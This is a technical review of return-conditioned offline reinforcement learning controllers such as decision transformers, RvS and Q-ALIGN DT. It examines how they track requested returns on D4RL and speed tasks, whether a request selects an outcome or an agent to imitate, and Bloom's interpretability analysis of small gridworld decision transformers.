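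A context of 20 steps contains 20 return tokens, 20 state tokens and 19 past action tokens. Even if each return token got half as much weight as each of the others, the returns together would get about a fifth of the total. The maps cover only the first layer of a network that typically has three, so information about the requested return can still reach the action indirectly, through earlier state and action tokens that picked it up. An average over whole episodes could also hide a few moments when the return mattered a lot.

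Kim and colleagues also cite Lawson and Qureshi (2023), who took the attention parameters that a network had learned for one simulated robot and put them into a network for another. Performance hardly fell, so the fine detail of an attention map may not reveal much about how the network chooses actions.

A more direct test is to change the input and measure the result. On hopper medium, Kim and colleagues replaced the returns, the earlier states and the actions with zeros, one at a time, always keeping the current state. The decision transformer's score fell slightly in each case. The score of Decision ConvFormer, their own design, fell by over 40 per cent without the returns or without the earlier states, but did not fall without the actions.

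This agrees with the low attention weights, but setting the return to 0 also asks the controller to earn nothing, so a controller that follows the return signal should score badly. Decision ConvFormer's large drop could therefore mean either that it followed the signal or that the unfamiliar input disrupted it. The decision transformer's small drop is also hard to reconcile with the sweeps on the same dataset, where it did clearly better than a constant controller. Perhaps it uses the return within the range of the recordings and reverts to its usual behaviour outside that range.

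The best evidence on dilution comes from versions of RADT that Tanaka and colleagues trained with parts removed. One version added only an attention step, with all its weight on return tokens, to a network that processed states and actions. If a low share of attention were the main obstacle, this should have solved most of the problem. Instead of this step, a second version used each return-to-go to rescale and shift the features of the same time step directly.

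| Reduction in error compared with the decision transformer | ant | halfcheetah | hopper | walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to returns only | 26% | 15% | 1% | 13% |
| Direct rescaling only | 81% | 72% | 41% | 44% |
| Full RADT | 85% | 75% | 64% | 50% |

Giving the returns all the weight in their own attention step helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from a mechanism that doesn't use attention to returns. So Tanaka and colleagues were probably right that the requested return has too little effect on the features, but the share of attention it receives seems to be a minor part of the reason.

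### A number with other uses

A network can also depend heavily on the return-to-go without using it as a target. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go as input so that actions would depend on desired future returns rather than past rewards. But the input still contains the past rewards, because each one is the difference between two successive returns-to-go.

Those rewards are redundant under standard assumptions, but Wang and colleagues describe two situations where they could still help. In some tasks, the reward contains information missing from the observations. In others, two states look almost the same but earn very different rewards, and the reward helps the network learn to tell them apart.

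*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* offers some evidence from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, hammers a nail or opens a door. In these tasks, small changes in the state can cause large jumps in reward. A module that applied each return-to-go only to the state from the same step worked well on the running robots but poorly on Adroit. Modules that compared the whole series of returns with the whole series of states did better, which the paper attributes to events that are visible in the rewards but not in the states.

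The comparison is less clear than it looks. The best single version of the whole-series module averaged 48.3 on six Adroit datasets. Simply attaching each return-to-go to the state from the same step averaged 45.6, and the ordinary decision transformer 32.2. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require comparing whole series. (The simple version still allowed the transformer to work out past rewards from successive steps, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.)

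Past rewards seem to matter very little on the running robots. Wang and colleagues trained a decision transformer that could attend to only the latest return-to-go. Its scores on the nine D4RL datasets differed from the ordinary version's by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. If the ordinary network had relied on past rewards, hiding them should have lowered its scores more than that.

The return-to-go can also act as a clock or a measure of distance. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) says that decreasing returns-to-go make the policy aware of its distance to the target state. The return-to-go gives this distance exactly when every step has a reward of −1 until the controller reaches the goal, because a return-to-go of −3 then means that the goal is three steps away. If the goal is eight steps away, a user who requests −3 gives the network false information about its distance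 from the goal. A network that uses the number as a distance might turn too early and miss the goal.

For a robot that runs at a steady pace, the return-to-go is roughly the reward per step multiplied by the number of steps left. Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward per step varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its average. Then about 96 per cent of the variance in the return-to-go comes from the time left, and only 4 per cent from how well the robot runs. A user who doubles the requested return at the start wants a faster run, but in the training data, twice the return-to-go almost always meant twice as much time left.

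The decision transformer also receives a marker for the time step, so it could in principle separate pace from time by comparing the return-to-go with that marker. RvS divides the return-to-go by the number of steps left, so its network does not have to make this comparison. This may partly explain why RvS responds more strongly to the requested return, although RvS also lacks the decision transformer's history and attention.

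An experimenter can separate the request from past rewards by adding the same amount to every return-to-go in the context, which changes the request but not the apparent rewards. Changing only the earlier returns-to-go alters the apparent rewards and keeps the current request the same. If only the second change affects the actions, the network is using the returns-to-go as a record of the past.

### Requests above anything in the data

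Users often request a higher return than any recording has, hoping the controller will extrapolate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain how the policy responds to such a request. No training example has a return that high, so the policy could respond in any way and still have a perfect training loss.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a small deterministic example with two states, where the best policy takes action $a_2$ in both and earns a return of 2. The recordings contain every action in every state but no episode that earned 2. In the first state, $a_1$ and $a_2$ appear equally often with a return of 1. When asked for 2, the controller in this example falls back on what it learned for a return of 1, so it sometimes takes $a_1$, which rules out earning 2.

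Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of RvS's collapse on walker2d medium-replay to the data, because most recordings there have low returns and few show how to respond to a request for a high return.

RvS did much worse on halfcheetah. Nguyen and colleagues requested the expert's return on every dataset, and that return is far higher than any in the halfcheetah medium and medium-replay recordings. RvS scored 16.2 on medium and −0.4 on medium-replay, the latter slightly below a random policy. Emmons and colleagues had tuned the request for each dataset, and their RvS scored around 40 on both. The decision transformer scored 42.5 on medium and 34.5 on medium-replay when the expert's return was requested.

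The decision transformer's apparent robustness to high requests probably came from ignoring the return input rather than from handling those requests better. DT-Concat, a version of the model, joins each return-to-go to its state in a single token, so attention can't select the state and leave out the return. This change improved tracking but removed the robustness.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the input the decision transformer ignores. On walker2d medium, it tracks requested returns poorly throughout, which fits a network that barely uses the return. On walker2d medium-replay, it tracks requests within the data's range fairly well, so the network must be using the return there. It may ignore only returns absent from its training data. This could happen because the network calculates a return token's attention weight partly from the return itself, so an unusually high return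 can get an unusually low weight. Nguyen and colleagues inferred the mechanism from behaviour and did not measure these weights.

The decision transformer's score doesn't always stay flat as the requested return changes, either. Kim and colleagues requested returns well above those in the data on hopper medium and on AntMaze, a maze navigation task for a robot, and the decision transformer's score dropped much more than Decision ConvFormer's. They took this as a sign that Decision ConvFormer better understands how to achieve returns higher than those it has seen. But an AntMaze episode earns either 0 or 1, so no controller can meet a request above 1. A steady score under impossible requests is useful, but it could come from treating all of those requests alike.

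### Training a controller to tolerate high requests

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). It has two parts, and the first changes how often training uses each recording. The method sorts the recordings into 20 bins by return and picks bin $b$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - r^\star|}{\kappa}\right).$$

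Here $f_b$ is the share of recordings in the bin, $\bar r_b$ is their average return, and $r^\star$ is the best return in the data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the first factor is 0.95 for a bin with 20% of the recordings and 0.5 for a bin with 1%, so large groups of poor episodes no longer dominate. The exponential factor favours bins whose average return is close to $r^\star$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly.

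The second part is a penalty that applies to the 5 per cent of recorded episodes with the highest returns. Training adds a random positive amount to all the returns-to-go in such an episode, so that the first one is at least as high as the best return in the data. It then penalises the network if its actions differ from the recorded ones. The network learns to imitate the best episodes when it is given any very high return.

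Nguyen and colleagues requested the expert's return throughout. They report that the average score across the nine D4RL datasets rose by 18 per cent for RvS, from 64.6 to 76.5, and by 8 per cent for the decision transformer, from 66.7 to 71.9.

Most of the improvement in RvS came from the penalty, which alone raised the average score to 73.1, while reweighting alone lowered it to 61.7. Almost two-thirds of the total gain came from halfcheetah medium and medium-replay, where RvS had collapsed and now scored 42.2 and 40.4. On four Atari games, the penalty and reweighting together raised the average from 50.6 to 87.1, again partly because of gains on games where the original had failed when asked for five times the best recorded return.

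CWBC makes controllers safer to use when the requested return is too high, but it isn't designed to make them deliver the return requested. Its penalty deliberately trains the network to treat different requests above the best recorded return alike. The network can still respond to changes in lower requests, although CWBC trains it on fewer of the poor recordings that demonstrate low returns. Nguyen and colleagues report scores and plots for these versions but no tracking errors.

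A simpler fix would be to cap every request at the best recorded return. The CWBC paper reports that the best request for RvS varied between datasets (on walker2d medium it was 0.8 times the best recorded return) and that a cap would prevent any extrapolation. With CWBC, RvS earned much more than the best recorded return on Qbert and Seaquest. The high request may not have caused this, since plain cloning also beat the best recorded return on Seaquest.

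### Why benchmark scores don't reveal an ignored request

Yang and Zhang describe requests for very large returns as the standard way to evaluate these controllers, and some exceed the fivefold requests of the original Atari tests. Kim and colleagues tried six requests for each network, up to 20 times the usual value on the running robots and 100 times on AntMaze, and reported the highest score. For hopper, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* requested a return of 7,200, more than twice the expert's average.

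A single high score can't show whether the achieved return follows the requested return, and reporting only the best result from several requests discards the other results needed to check. This evaluation also favours methods that train the policy to choose actions a critic rates highly. According to Yang and Zhang, these methods often drift towards high returns regardless of the request.

Choosing designs by this score can favour the controller that responds less to the requested return. For example, it would rank the original decision transformer above DT-Concat. Adding a few requests from the lower and middle parts of the recorded range would reverse that ranking.

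## What behaviour does a different request produce?

A sweep measures how much return a controller earns at each request, but very different behaviours can earn the same return. On halfcheetah, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort. If we ignore the penalty, a robot that runs at 5 metres per second for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000, and so does one that stands still for 500 steps and then runs at 10 metres per second for the remaining 500.

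Low returns are especially ambiguous. A walking robot can earn little because it walks slowly, moves at random, or sets off at full speed and falls over. Someone who asks a real robot for a low return probably wants the slow walk. In medicine, two treatment plans with the same overall score can carry different risks. When Pei and colleagues varied the request on a simulated treatment benchmark, a single controller moved between cautious and aggressive treatment, trading clinical return against the risk of adverse events.

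Yang and Zhang trained a variant of Q-ALIGN DT without updating its critic. At low requests, the walker2d and halfcheetah robots collapsed within the first few steps, and their returns dropped to almost zero. On a plot of returns, this would look like excellent tracking of a request near zero.

### Running speed at different requests

The standard version of Q-ALIGN DT does better. Yang and Zhang measured halfcheetah's average forward speed over a range of requests and found that higher requests made it run faster. For the controller trained on medium-expert data, they also plotted speed at every step, averaged over 30 runs. The speeds differed across the episode, so the robot wasn't just running at one pace and stopping once it had collected enough reward. They conclude that it adjusts its gait and speed to the request.

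The average speeds add little to the earlier tracking results, because the return on this task is nearly the sum of the speeds. The step-by-step plot is more informative, but it averages 30 runs, so it looks the same whether every run is moderately fast or some are fast and others slow. The pace also wasn't perfectly even. Yang and Zhang note that the controller sometimes puts off earning its return until later in the episode, which it can do because the request specifies only the total.

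### The request as a speed command

In the velocity-tracking test mentioned earlier, Yang and Zhang took controllers trained on halfcheetah medium-expert data and used only the request to make them hold a target speed for 200 steps. The reward at each step is

$$-\,|v_t - v_{\text{target}}|$$

minus a motor penalty, where $v_t$ is the current speed. The requests lay on a straight line between the best candidates for the slowest and fastest targets, which Yang and Zhang chose separately for every method.

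The comparison includes methods trained on the speed task itself. MACAW, from *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020), and PEARL train on many target speeds so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. Prompt-DT is a decision transformer that receives five steps of expert behaviour as a prompt.

| Method | Trained on | Average return | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
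| Prompt-DT with expert prompts | Speed task | −38.6 | 0.19 |
| MACAW | Speed task | −121.6 | 0.61 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Ordinary running | −142.3 | 0.71 |
| Prompt-DT without prompts | Speed task | −188.4 | 0.94 |
| PEARL | Speed task | −273.6 | 1.37 |
| RADT | Ordinary running | −754.7 | 3.77 |
| Decision ConvFormer | Ordinary running | −756.7 | 3.78 |
| Decision transformer | Ordinary running | −764.6 | 3.82 |
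| QT | Ordinary running | −824.6 | 4.12 |
| QCS | Ordinary running | −1,298.7 | 6.49 |

Q-ALIGN DT scores far higher than the other controllers trained on ordinary running, and it beats two of the results from training on the speed task. But a robot that ignored the target could also score quite well. The benchmark's target speeds range from 0 to 3 metres per second. If the test targets are spread evenly over that range, a robot that always ran at 1.5 metres per second would miss by 0.75 on average and score −150 before the motor penalty.

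A real robot would score somewhat worse than about −150, because it starts from a standstill and has to use its motors. Prompt-DT lost only 38.6 in total with expert prompts, so the losses from these two sources need not be larger than that. A realistic score for the constant-speed robot is therefore between about −150 and −189. Prompt-DT without prompts, which has little information about the target speed, is at the bottom of that range. Q-ALIGN DT's −142.3 is above the range, but perhaps not by much. One would have to plot its actual speed against each target to find out how well it followed them.

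Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from how badly the other controllers did. With an average target of 1.5, a loss of 3.8 per step suggests a speed of about 5.3 metres per second. The half-trained agent that recorded the medium data earned about 5 per step, so it ran at slightly over 5 metres per second. RADT, Decision ConvFormer and the decision transformer apparently ran at about that speed throughout, and none of the candidate requests slowed them down enough. Apart from the first steps of each episode, the recordings probably contain very little running below 3 metres per second, so these controllers failed on requests for which they had almost no examples.

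### How much the straight line explains

In the original task, a robot that runs at speed $v$ for 1,000 steps earns a return of about $1{,}000\,v$, minus the motor penalty. The requested return is therefore already close to a speed command, and a controller that tracks returns will run at about speed $v$ when the request is $1{,}000\,v$. Choosing the two end points by trial corrects for the penalty.

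The controller also never receives the new task's reward. Yang and Zhang kept reducing the return-to-go by the ordinary running reward, and they kept the scale of a 1,000-step episode although the test stops after 200. The robot is the same, and they discarded the three position readings that the new task adds. The test therefore measures how well the controller tracks low requested returns, with the result expressed as a speed. Q-ALIGN DT can still run much more slowly than the agents that recorded its data, which is notable. But the same method wouldn't work for a feature that the return doesn't determine, such as how high the robot lifts its feet.

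Yang and Zhang also tried faster targets, this time over 1,000 steps. The next table gives the loss per step in the best episode at each target speed.

| Target speed | Decision transformer | RADT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 2.45 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 3.63 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 4.10 | 2.10 | 2.37 |
| 9 | 3.25 | 3.89 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 3.26 | 1.49 |

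Q-ALIGN DT has the lowest average loss, 1.64, though RADT has a lower loss at 6, 7 and 8. A robot that held a constant 7 metres per second would have a loss of 1.71 before the penalty for motor use, so the average is again weak evidence of speed control.

These losses are surprisingly large for a controller that tracks returns so well. On the same medium-expert data, Q-ALIGN DT's tracking error is 1.24 D4RL points, or about 0.15 of reward per step. But the speed test penalises every moment spent above or below the target, whereas fast and slow moments cancel out in a return. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since the robot has to accelerate first and its speed probably varies within each stride. The requests chosen using the straight line may also have been slightly wrong. Still, a user who needs a steady speed can't assume that a controller with accurate returns will hold one.

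The decision transformer's loss jumps from 1.09 to 3.63 between targets of 6 and 7, then falls from 4.10 to 2.41 as the target rises from 8 to 10. A robot that ran at about 12 metres per second, roughly the expert's speed, for all three of the fastest targets would produce nearly the same losses. The decision transformer seems to have had two speeds, one for each agent in its training data.

### Choosing an outcome or choosing an agent

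The medium-expert datasets of Fu and colleagues combine recordings from a half-trained agent and an expert. A high return therefore means that the episode went well and that the expert was probably in control. A network trained on this data could use the requested return to produce actions that lead to that return, or just to select which agent to imitate.

A formula separates these two effects. Let $k$ be the agent that made a recording and $h$ the history so far. The ideal controller's action probabilities are then

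$$P(a \mid h, z) = \sum_k P(k \mid h, z)\; P(a \mid h, z, k) .$$

If the request works by choosing an agent, it changes only $P(k \mid h, z)$, the probability that each agent $k$ was in control. If it works by choosing an outcome, it changes $P(a \mid h, z, k)$, so the controller favours those of agent $k$'s possible actions that led to a return of $z$. An ideal controller uses the request in both ways, in proportions that depend on the data.

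A controller that only chooses which agent to imitate can't deliver returns that none of the agents normally earned. It also copies that agent's other habits, so a request for a low return may produce clumsy behaviour when the user wanted restraint.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this kind of hidden variable. It treats each recording as produced by an unobserved combination of task and expert, and argues that the resulting problem for imitation remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of events. The hidden variable can also be something other than an agent, such as a goal location. In grid-world experiments, *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) found that drawing a slightly different request for each episode worked better than using a fixed one. It suggests that this is because a particular request biases the network towards particular goal locations.

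The clearest published case of apparent agent selection is RvS on walker2d medium-expert. Emmons and colleagues varied the requested return and found that the achieved return matched only the two clusters in the data. Requesting a D4RL score of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced 105. They say the network in effect imitates a subset of the demonstrations.

*Waypoint Transformer* (2023) repeated the test with a design that uses a second network to predict intermediate targets from the state and the request. The medium agent scores around 80 on this dataset and the expert around 110. Neither RvS nor the new design could follow requests between 70 and 100, but the new design did better between 30 and 60. The paper suggests that data in the gap may be too scarce. If so, the network might aim for the requested outcome and still fail there. It is also unclear what the robot did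 to score 30 to 60. It may have walked more slowly than either agent, or walked like the medium agent and fallen earlier.

Tracking errors can't show whether a controller follows each request or switches between two behaviours either. On halfcheetah medium-expert, cloning the two agents separately would give scores of roughly 43 and 93. A controller that switched between those scores halfway would have an RMSE of about 19, and one that followed requests perfectly within that range but could not go outside it would have an RMSE of about 16. The measured errors are 19.8 for the decision transformer, 17.9 for Decision ConvFormer and 17.6 for RADT. The decision transformer's error is closest to that of the switching controller, as in the speed test, but the errors of the two hypothetical controllers are only about three points apart.

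The medium datasets are more useful here because each comes from a single agent, so a request can't work by choosing which agent to imitate. Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT on the medium data for ant, and higher requests again made the robot move faster. That is good evidence that its request does more than choose an agent, although its critic gives it information that plain imitation lacks. The decision transformer also tracks requests to some extent on hopper medium, but a low return on hopper often means an early fall, so the model may be meeting low requests by falling over.

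### MemoryDT at requests of 0 and 0.9

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes MemoryDT, a small decision transformer trained by Joseph Bloom that shows both effects at once. On a small grid, the agent starts beside a ball or a key and walks down a corridor with a ball on one side of the far end and a key on the other. It earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the first one, and nothing for reaching the wrong one or running out of time. The layout has only four versions.

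Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to solve the task, then recorded 24,000 episodes of it at two temperatures. The agent divides its scores for the actions by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal and the agent's choices more random. A third of the episodes used a temperature of 1, the agent's normal behaviour, and two-thirds used 5. MemoryDT, which has three layers, learned from both. Since the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go stays equal to the requested return throughout the episode.

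At a request of 0.9, MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and goes to it. At a request of 0, it follows the same route with high confidence but turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

Imitating the more random agent wouldn't by itself make MemoryDT prefer the wrong turn. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of an agent's choices more even but never changes their order, so the correct turn remains the most likely one. If an agent can only turn left or right and turns correctly 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it still turns correctly about 71 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5. MemoryDT prefers the wrong turn because, in most of the recorded episodes that reached the end of the corridor and earned nothing, the agent had gone to the wrong object.

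The network's behaviour away from the usual route looks more like agent selection. Bloom moved the agent by hand to places it would not normally reach and read off the network's preferences. At a request of 0, the preferences there were much more spread out, and some of the probability went to useless actions such as dropping an object. That never happened at 0.9. Walking to the wrong object is a quicker way to fail than acting randomly, but random actions are typical of the high-temperature recordings, which probably supplied most of the failures. Bloom describes the request as leaking some information about which agent the network is simulating, though imperfectly, because the more random agent sometimes succeeds. Leaving the usual route is another clue, which Bloom suggests can push the network towards imitating the more random agent.

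MemoryDT departs from its routine in one layout, where the first object is a key and the matching key is at the upper end of the junction. At a request of about 0.9, it seems not to settle on a direction there. If it always takes its most likely action, it turns right twice, which brings the first object back into view, then turns right once more and collects the reward. At a request of 0 in the same position, it turns towards the ball, the wrong object, 88 per cent of the time. It evidently has the information it needs to tell the objects apart, so it is unclear why it looks at the first one again. Perhaps the original agent also did this, and MemoryDT copied it along with the successful behaviour.

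The request also has little effect beyond success or failure. In this task a later success usually earns less, so an intermediate request should produce a slow success, but Bloom found that MemoryDT had not learned the relationship between time and return. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, a follow-up, gives the best possible return as 0.892 and says that a high request leads to actions that fit "the reference class of other agents that got this reward". It also reports that the network doesn't always reverse its choice of turn when the first object changes, although the task requires it to. These are observations of one small network, many of them made by exploring it by hand, so they illustrate the two effects but don't show how common either is.

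### An experiment that would separate them

The most direct test is to train on data in which every agent earns the same range of returns. For halfcheetah, an experimenter could train two agents with visibly different gaits, record both at many speeds, and balance the recordings so that each return is equally common for both. At the start of an episode, the request would then contain no information about the agent:

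$$P(k \mid h, z) = P(k \mid h) .$$

If the robot still ran faster when higher returns were requested, it would be responding to the requested outcome, and its gait would show which agent it was imitating. If its speed no longer changed, an earlier response on ordinary medium-expert data probably came from choosing which agent to imitate.

Leaving some behaviour out of the training data is a simpler but weaker test. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) has a suitable dataset, though it was built for another purpose. It contains halfcheetah recordings at 31 target speeds from 0 to 3, with 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 held out for testing. A controller that produced a held-out speed on request couldn't be copying any single recorded agent. The gaps would have to be wider, though, because the training data include speeds only 0.1 away from the held-out ones.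 A failure would also be hard to interpret, since it could come from a lack of examples, as *Waypoint Transformer* suggests for walker2d.

For MemoryDT, the balanced version would require only new recordings of the same agent. The recordings at Bloom's two temperatures would need the same proportion of successes and failures, which means collecting many more episodes at a temperature of 1 to find enough failures. After retraining, a request of 0 should still lead to the wrong object if the network selects actions according to the outcome they produce. If the scattered preferences off the usual route came from imitating the more random agent, they should become about equally scattered at requests of 0 and 0.9.

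## What happens inside the network when the request changes?

MemoryDT walks to a different object when the request drops from 0.9 to 0, so some part of the network must make the action depend on the request. To find that part, a researcher has to measure the network's internal signals and then change them. Bloom did most of the published work of this kind on return-conditioned controllers, studying two small decision transformers trained on gridworlds, which are simple tasks on a grid of squares.

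### A one-layer network among moving obstacles

Before MemoryDT, Joseph Bloom analysed an even simpler network in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. The network controls an agent that must reach a goal square in the corner of a grid while obstacles move around at random. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. It earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for arriving later, and 0 if time runs out first. Walking into an obstacle or a wall earns −1 and ends the episode.

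Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on this task and kept the episodes it produced while learning, so the recordings range from bad to good. Of the decision transformers Bloom then trained, the most reliable had one layer, vectors of length 128, two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own weights) and a context of a single time step. The network therefore chooses each action from two tokens, one for the return-to-go and one for the state. The only reward comes at the end of an episode, so the return-to-go stays equal to the request.

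Bloom also removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector in ordinary transformers, and some other nonlinear steps. This made the network easier to analyse.

The curve of achieved against requested return is S-shaped, not straight. Bloom judged that the agent follows requests reliably only near −1, 0 and 1, where it fails, survives until time runs out, and reaches the goal, respectively. No episode can earn a return between −1 and 0, so training included no such requests. Each return between 0 and 1 corresponds to a particular arrival time, which is hard to hit when obstacles get in the way. The recordings also contain few low positive returns. An agent asked for 0.3 tends to earn closer to 0.8, which is much more common in the data.

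A reader of the post objected that random obstacles don't necessarily harm calibration, since early and late arrivals could average out. Bloom agreed that this might be true with unlimited data, and suggested that training also does little to improve the network's timing, because a mistimed arrival probably adds very little to the training loss.

In practice, the request selects one of three outcomes. The next table shows what the agent avoids in each. Bloom used 0.90 for the highest request because the time penalty makes a return of 1 impossible.

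| Does the agent avoid … | Request −1 | Request 0 | Request 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walls? | yes | yes | yes |
| obstacles? | no | yes | yes |
| the goal? | yes | yes | no |

At a request of −1, the agent could also fail by walking into a wall, but it apparently never learned to do so.

### Splitting a preference into contributions

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention head adds its output to this vector, and so does the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately after attention. The network multiplies the state token's final vector by a set of weights to get a score for each action, called a logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes how researchers studying language models can split the difference between two logits into one contribution from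 each component, because the final vector is a sum.

In Bloom's network, the preference for stepping forward over turning right is

$$\ell_{\text{forward}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = u \cdot (e_s + h_0 + h_1 + m) .$$

Here $e_s$ is the initial vector of the state token, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the outputs of the two heads, $m$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, and $u$ is the difference between the output weights for the two actions. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A preference of 1 makes "forward" about 2.7 times as likely as "right".

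The first term, $e_s$, doesn't depend on the request. Bloom estimated how much the square directly in front of the agent adds to the preference through this term. The network receives two numbers for each square, an object code and a colour code. Its learned weights for the square ahead are 0.27 on the object code and −0.742 on the colour code.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to "forward" over "right" |
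|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The state token alone strongly discourages walking into walls, mildly encourages entering the goal and has almost no effect on moving into obstacles. This probably explains why the agent avoids walls even when the user requests −1.

The object codes also caused early versions that learned to avoid obstacles to avoid the goal, because the network processes an obstacle (code 6) as three-quarters of a goal (code 8). Bloom corrected this by training more often on the last step of each episode. A later version with a better encoding gave mostly similar results and was somewhat easier to interpret.

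### Removing one part at a time

Attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits, but an attention head can also act indirectly by changing what the feed-forward layer does. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's output and observes how the behaviour changes, which captures both effects. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues for such interventions in general because attention patterns alone reveal correlations, not causes.

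Bloom mainly used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. Setting the output to zero gave similar results.

| Component removed | Request | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Enters the goal from above |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward layer | −1 | Approaches the goal from the left |

Goal avoidance depends on head 0 when the agent comes from above, and on the feed-forward layer when it comes from the left. Obstacle avoidance depends on head 1. The feed-forward layer also amplifies the outputs of both heads.

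Head 0 suppresses steps into the goal at low requests but doesn't promote them at high ones. Head 1 suppresses steps into obstacles at high requests but doesn't promote them at −1. The attraction to the goal comes mainly from the state token, whatever the request. So the request seems to affect behaviour largely by determining which forward steps the network suppresses.

The difference between the two approaches to the goal counts against the idea that one component represents "earn nothing" or "avoid the goal". The goal always stays in the same corner and keeps the same colour, so the network could recognise it by the surrounding walls as easily as by the goal square itself, and those walls look different from above and from the left. Bloom cites such correlations as a reason parts of the network remain hard to explain.

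### How the network avoids obstacles

Only the attention heads can move information from the return token to the state token, where the network reads off the action. Bloom split head 1 into two parts to explain how it does this. The query–key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head reads from, and the output–value (OV) circuit determines what it writes after reading them.

The head has only two tokens to read. If it puts a weight of $w$ on the return token, it puts $1-w$ on the state token, and its direct contribution to the forward preference is

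$$w\,c_R + (1-w)\,c_S ,$$

where $c_R$ is what it would contribute if it read only the return token, and $c_S$ if it read only the state token. With invented values of $c_R = 1$ and $c_S = -3$ for an obstacle ahead, a weight of 0.9 on the return gives 0.6, a slight push forward. A weight of 0.1 gives −2.6, a strong push against moving forward.

Bloom's account of obstacle avoidance at high requests has four steps:

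1. When the square ahead is not empty, the QK circuit shifts the head's attention from the return token to the state token.
2. The OV circuit then lowers the score for "forward" if the object code ahead is high, as it is for obstacles and the goal.
3. Less attention to the return token also removes a push towards "forward" that the return would have supplied.
4. The feed-forward layer amplifies the result, which helps it outweigh the state token's own tendency to go forward.

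These steps don't yet explain why the circuit should behave differently at a request of −1. The likely answer lies in how the network encodes the request. The return token is a learned vector multiplied by the requested number, so the head's attention score for that token contains a term proportional to the request:

$$\text{score} = z \times (\text{match between state and return}) + \text{a part that doesn't depend on } z .$$

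If an object ahead makes the match negative, a request of 0.9 lowers the attention to the return token, while a request of −1 raises it. The head would then read the obstacle at 0.9 and largely miss it at −1, as it must to produce the behaviour. At a request of 0, the first term disappears and the prediction depends on the rest of the score. Bloom's descriptions of the behaviour at 0 differ. The post's table of behaviours lists the agent as avoiding obstacles at 0, but elsewhere Bloom says avoidance starts at a request of about 0.2 to 0.3.

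The explanation also has a gap at the high end. The goal has a higher object code than an obstacle, so the second step should suppress entering the goal even more strongly, yet at 0.90 the agent enters it. The state token favours the goal over an obstacle by 1.28, which may offset the extra suppression, but Bloom doesn't show the whole sum for both cases.

### Is the push towards "forward" a meaning or a bias?

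Bloom found that the return token's vector points partly in the "forward" direction. Its dot product with the forward-over-right direction is about 1.13, compared with −0.16 for the right-over-left direction. If an attention head copied this vector unchanged to the state token, raising the requested return from 0 to 0.9 would increase the logit difference between "forward" and "right" by about 1.02, multiplying the odds of "forward" over "right" by about 2.8.

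The figure of 1.13 is hypothetical because the network doesn't read any action from the return token. A head multiplies the vector by its own weights before writing to the state token, so 1.13 describes a tendency of the input, and the actual push could be larger, smaller or reversed.

The tendency probably reflects the training data. An agent that reaches the goal quickly spends a larger share of its steps moving forward than one that wanders until time runs out, so high returns are correlated with forward steps. A controller can learn this correlation without connecting the number to the return it represents.

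A push of this kind can't produce the behaviour in the avoidance table. It would add the same amount to "forward" whatever is in front of the agent, so lowering the request would make the agent less likely to enter both obstacles and the goal. But lowering it from 0.90 to −1 makes the agent start entering obstacles and stop entering the goal. A reader of the post asked whether the controller at −1 was roughly the controller at 1 with a bias towards turning left, and Bloom replied by pointing to the table.

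So the push by itself is a bias, an example of surface numerical dependence. The part of the request's effect that matches its name comes from combining the request with what lies ahead. Bloom describes the network as having learned three-term rules, in which a request and some feature of the state lead to an action. A few such rules are enough to obtain roughly −1, 0 or a high return, but they aren't a general procedure for earning a requested amount. The poor match at a request of 0.3 fits that interpretation.

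Bloom did not test this, but one could do so by removing the "forward" part of the return token's vector and repeating the sweep of requests. If the agent still switched between its three outcomes, the switching would not depend on the push.

### How much the small model can establish

Bloom calls the analysis a "proof of concept" and doesn't consider it rigorous evidence. The ablations are the strongest part, because Bloom changed the network and saw its behaviour change. The account of the circuit relies more on inspecting weights and on example situations that Bloom found by playing the game by hand, so it could easily miss exceptions. The documentation for Bloom's code, also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, lists a stricter check, causal scrubbing, as future work. Causal scrubbing replaces internal signals in every way that should make no difference if the proposed explanation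 is correct.

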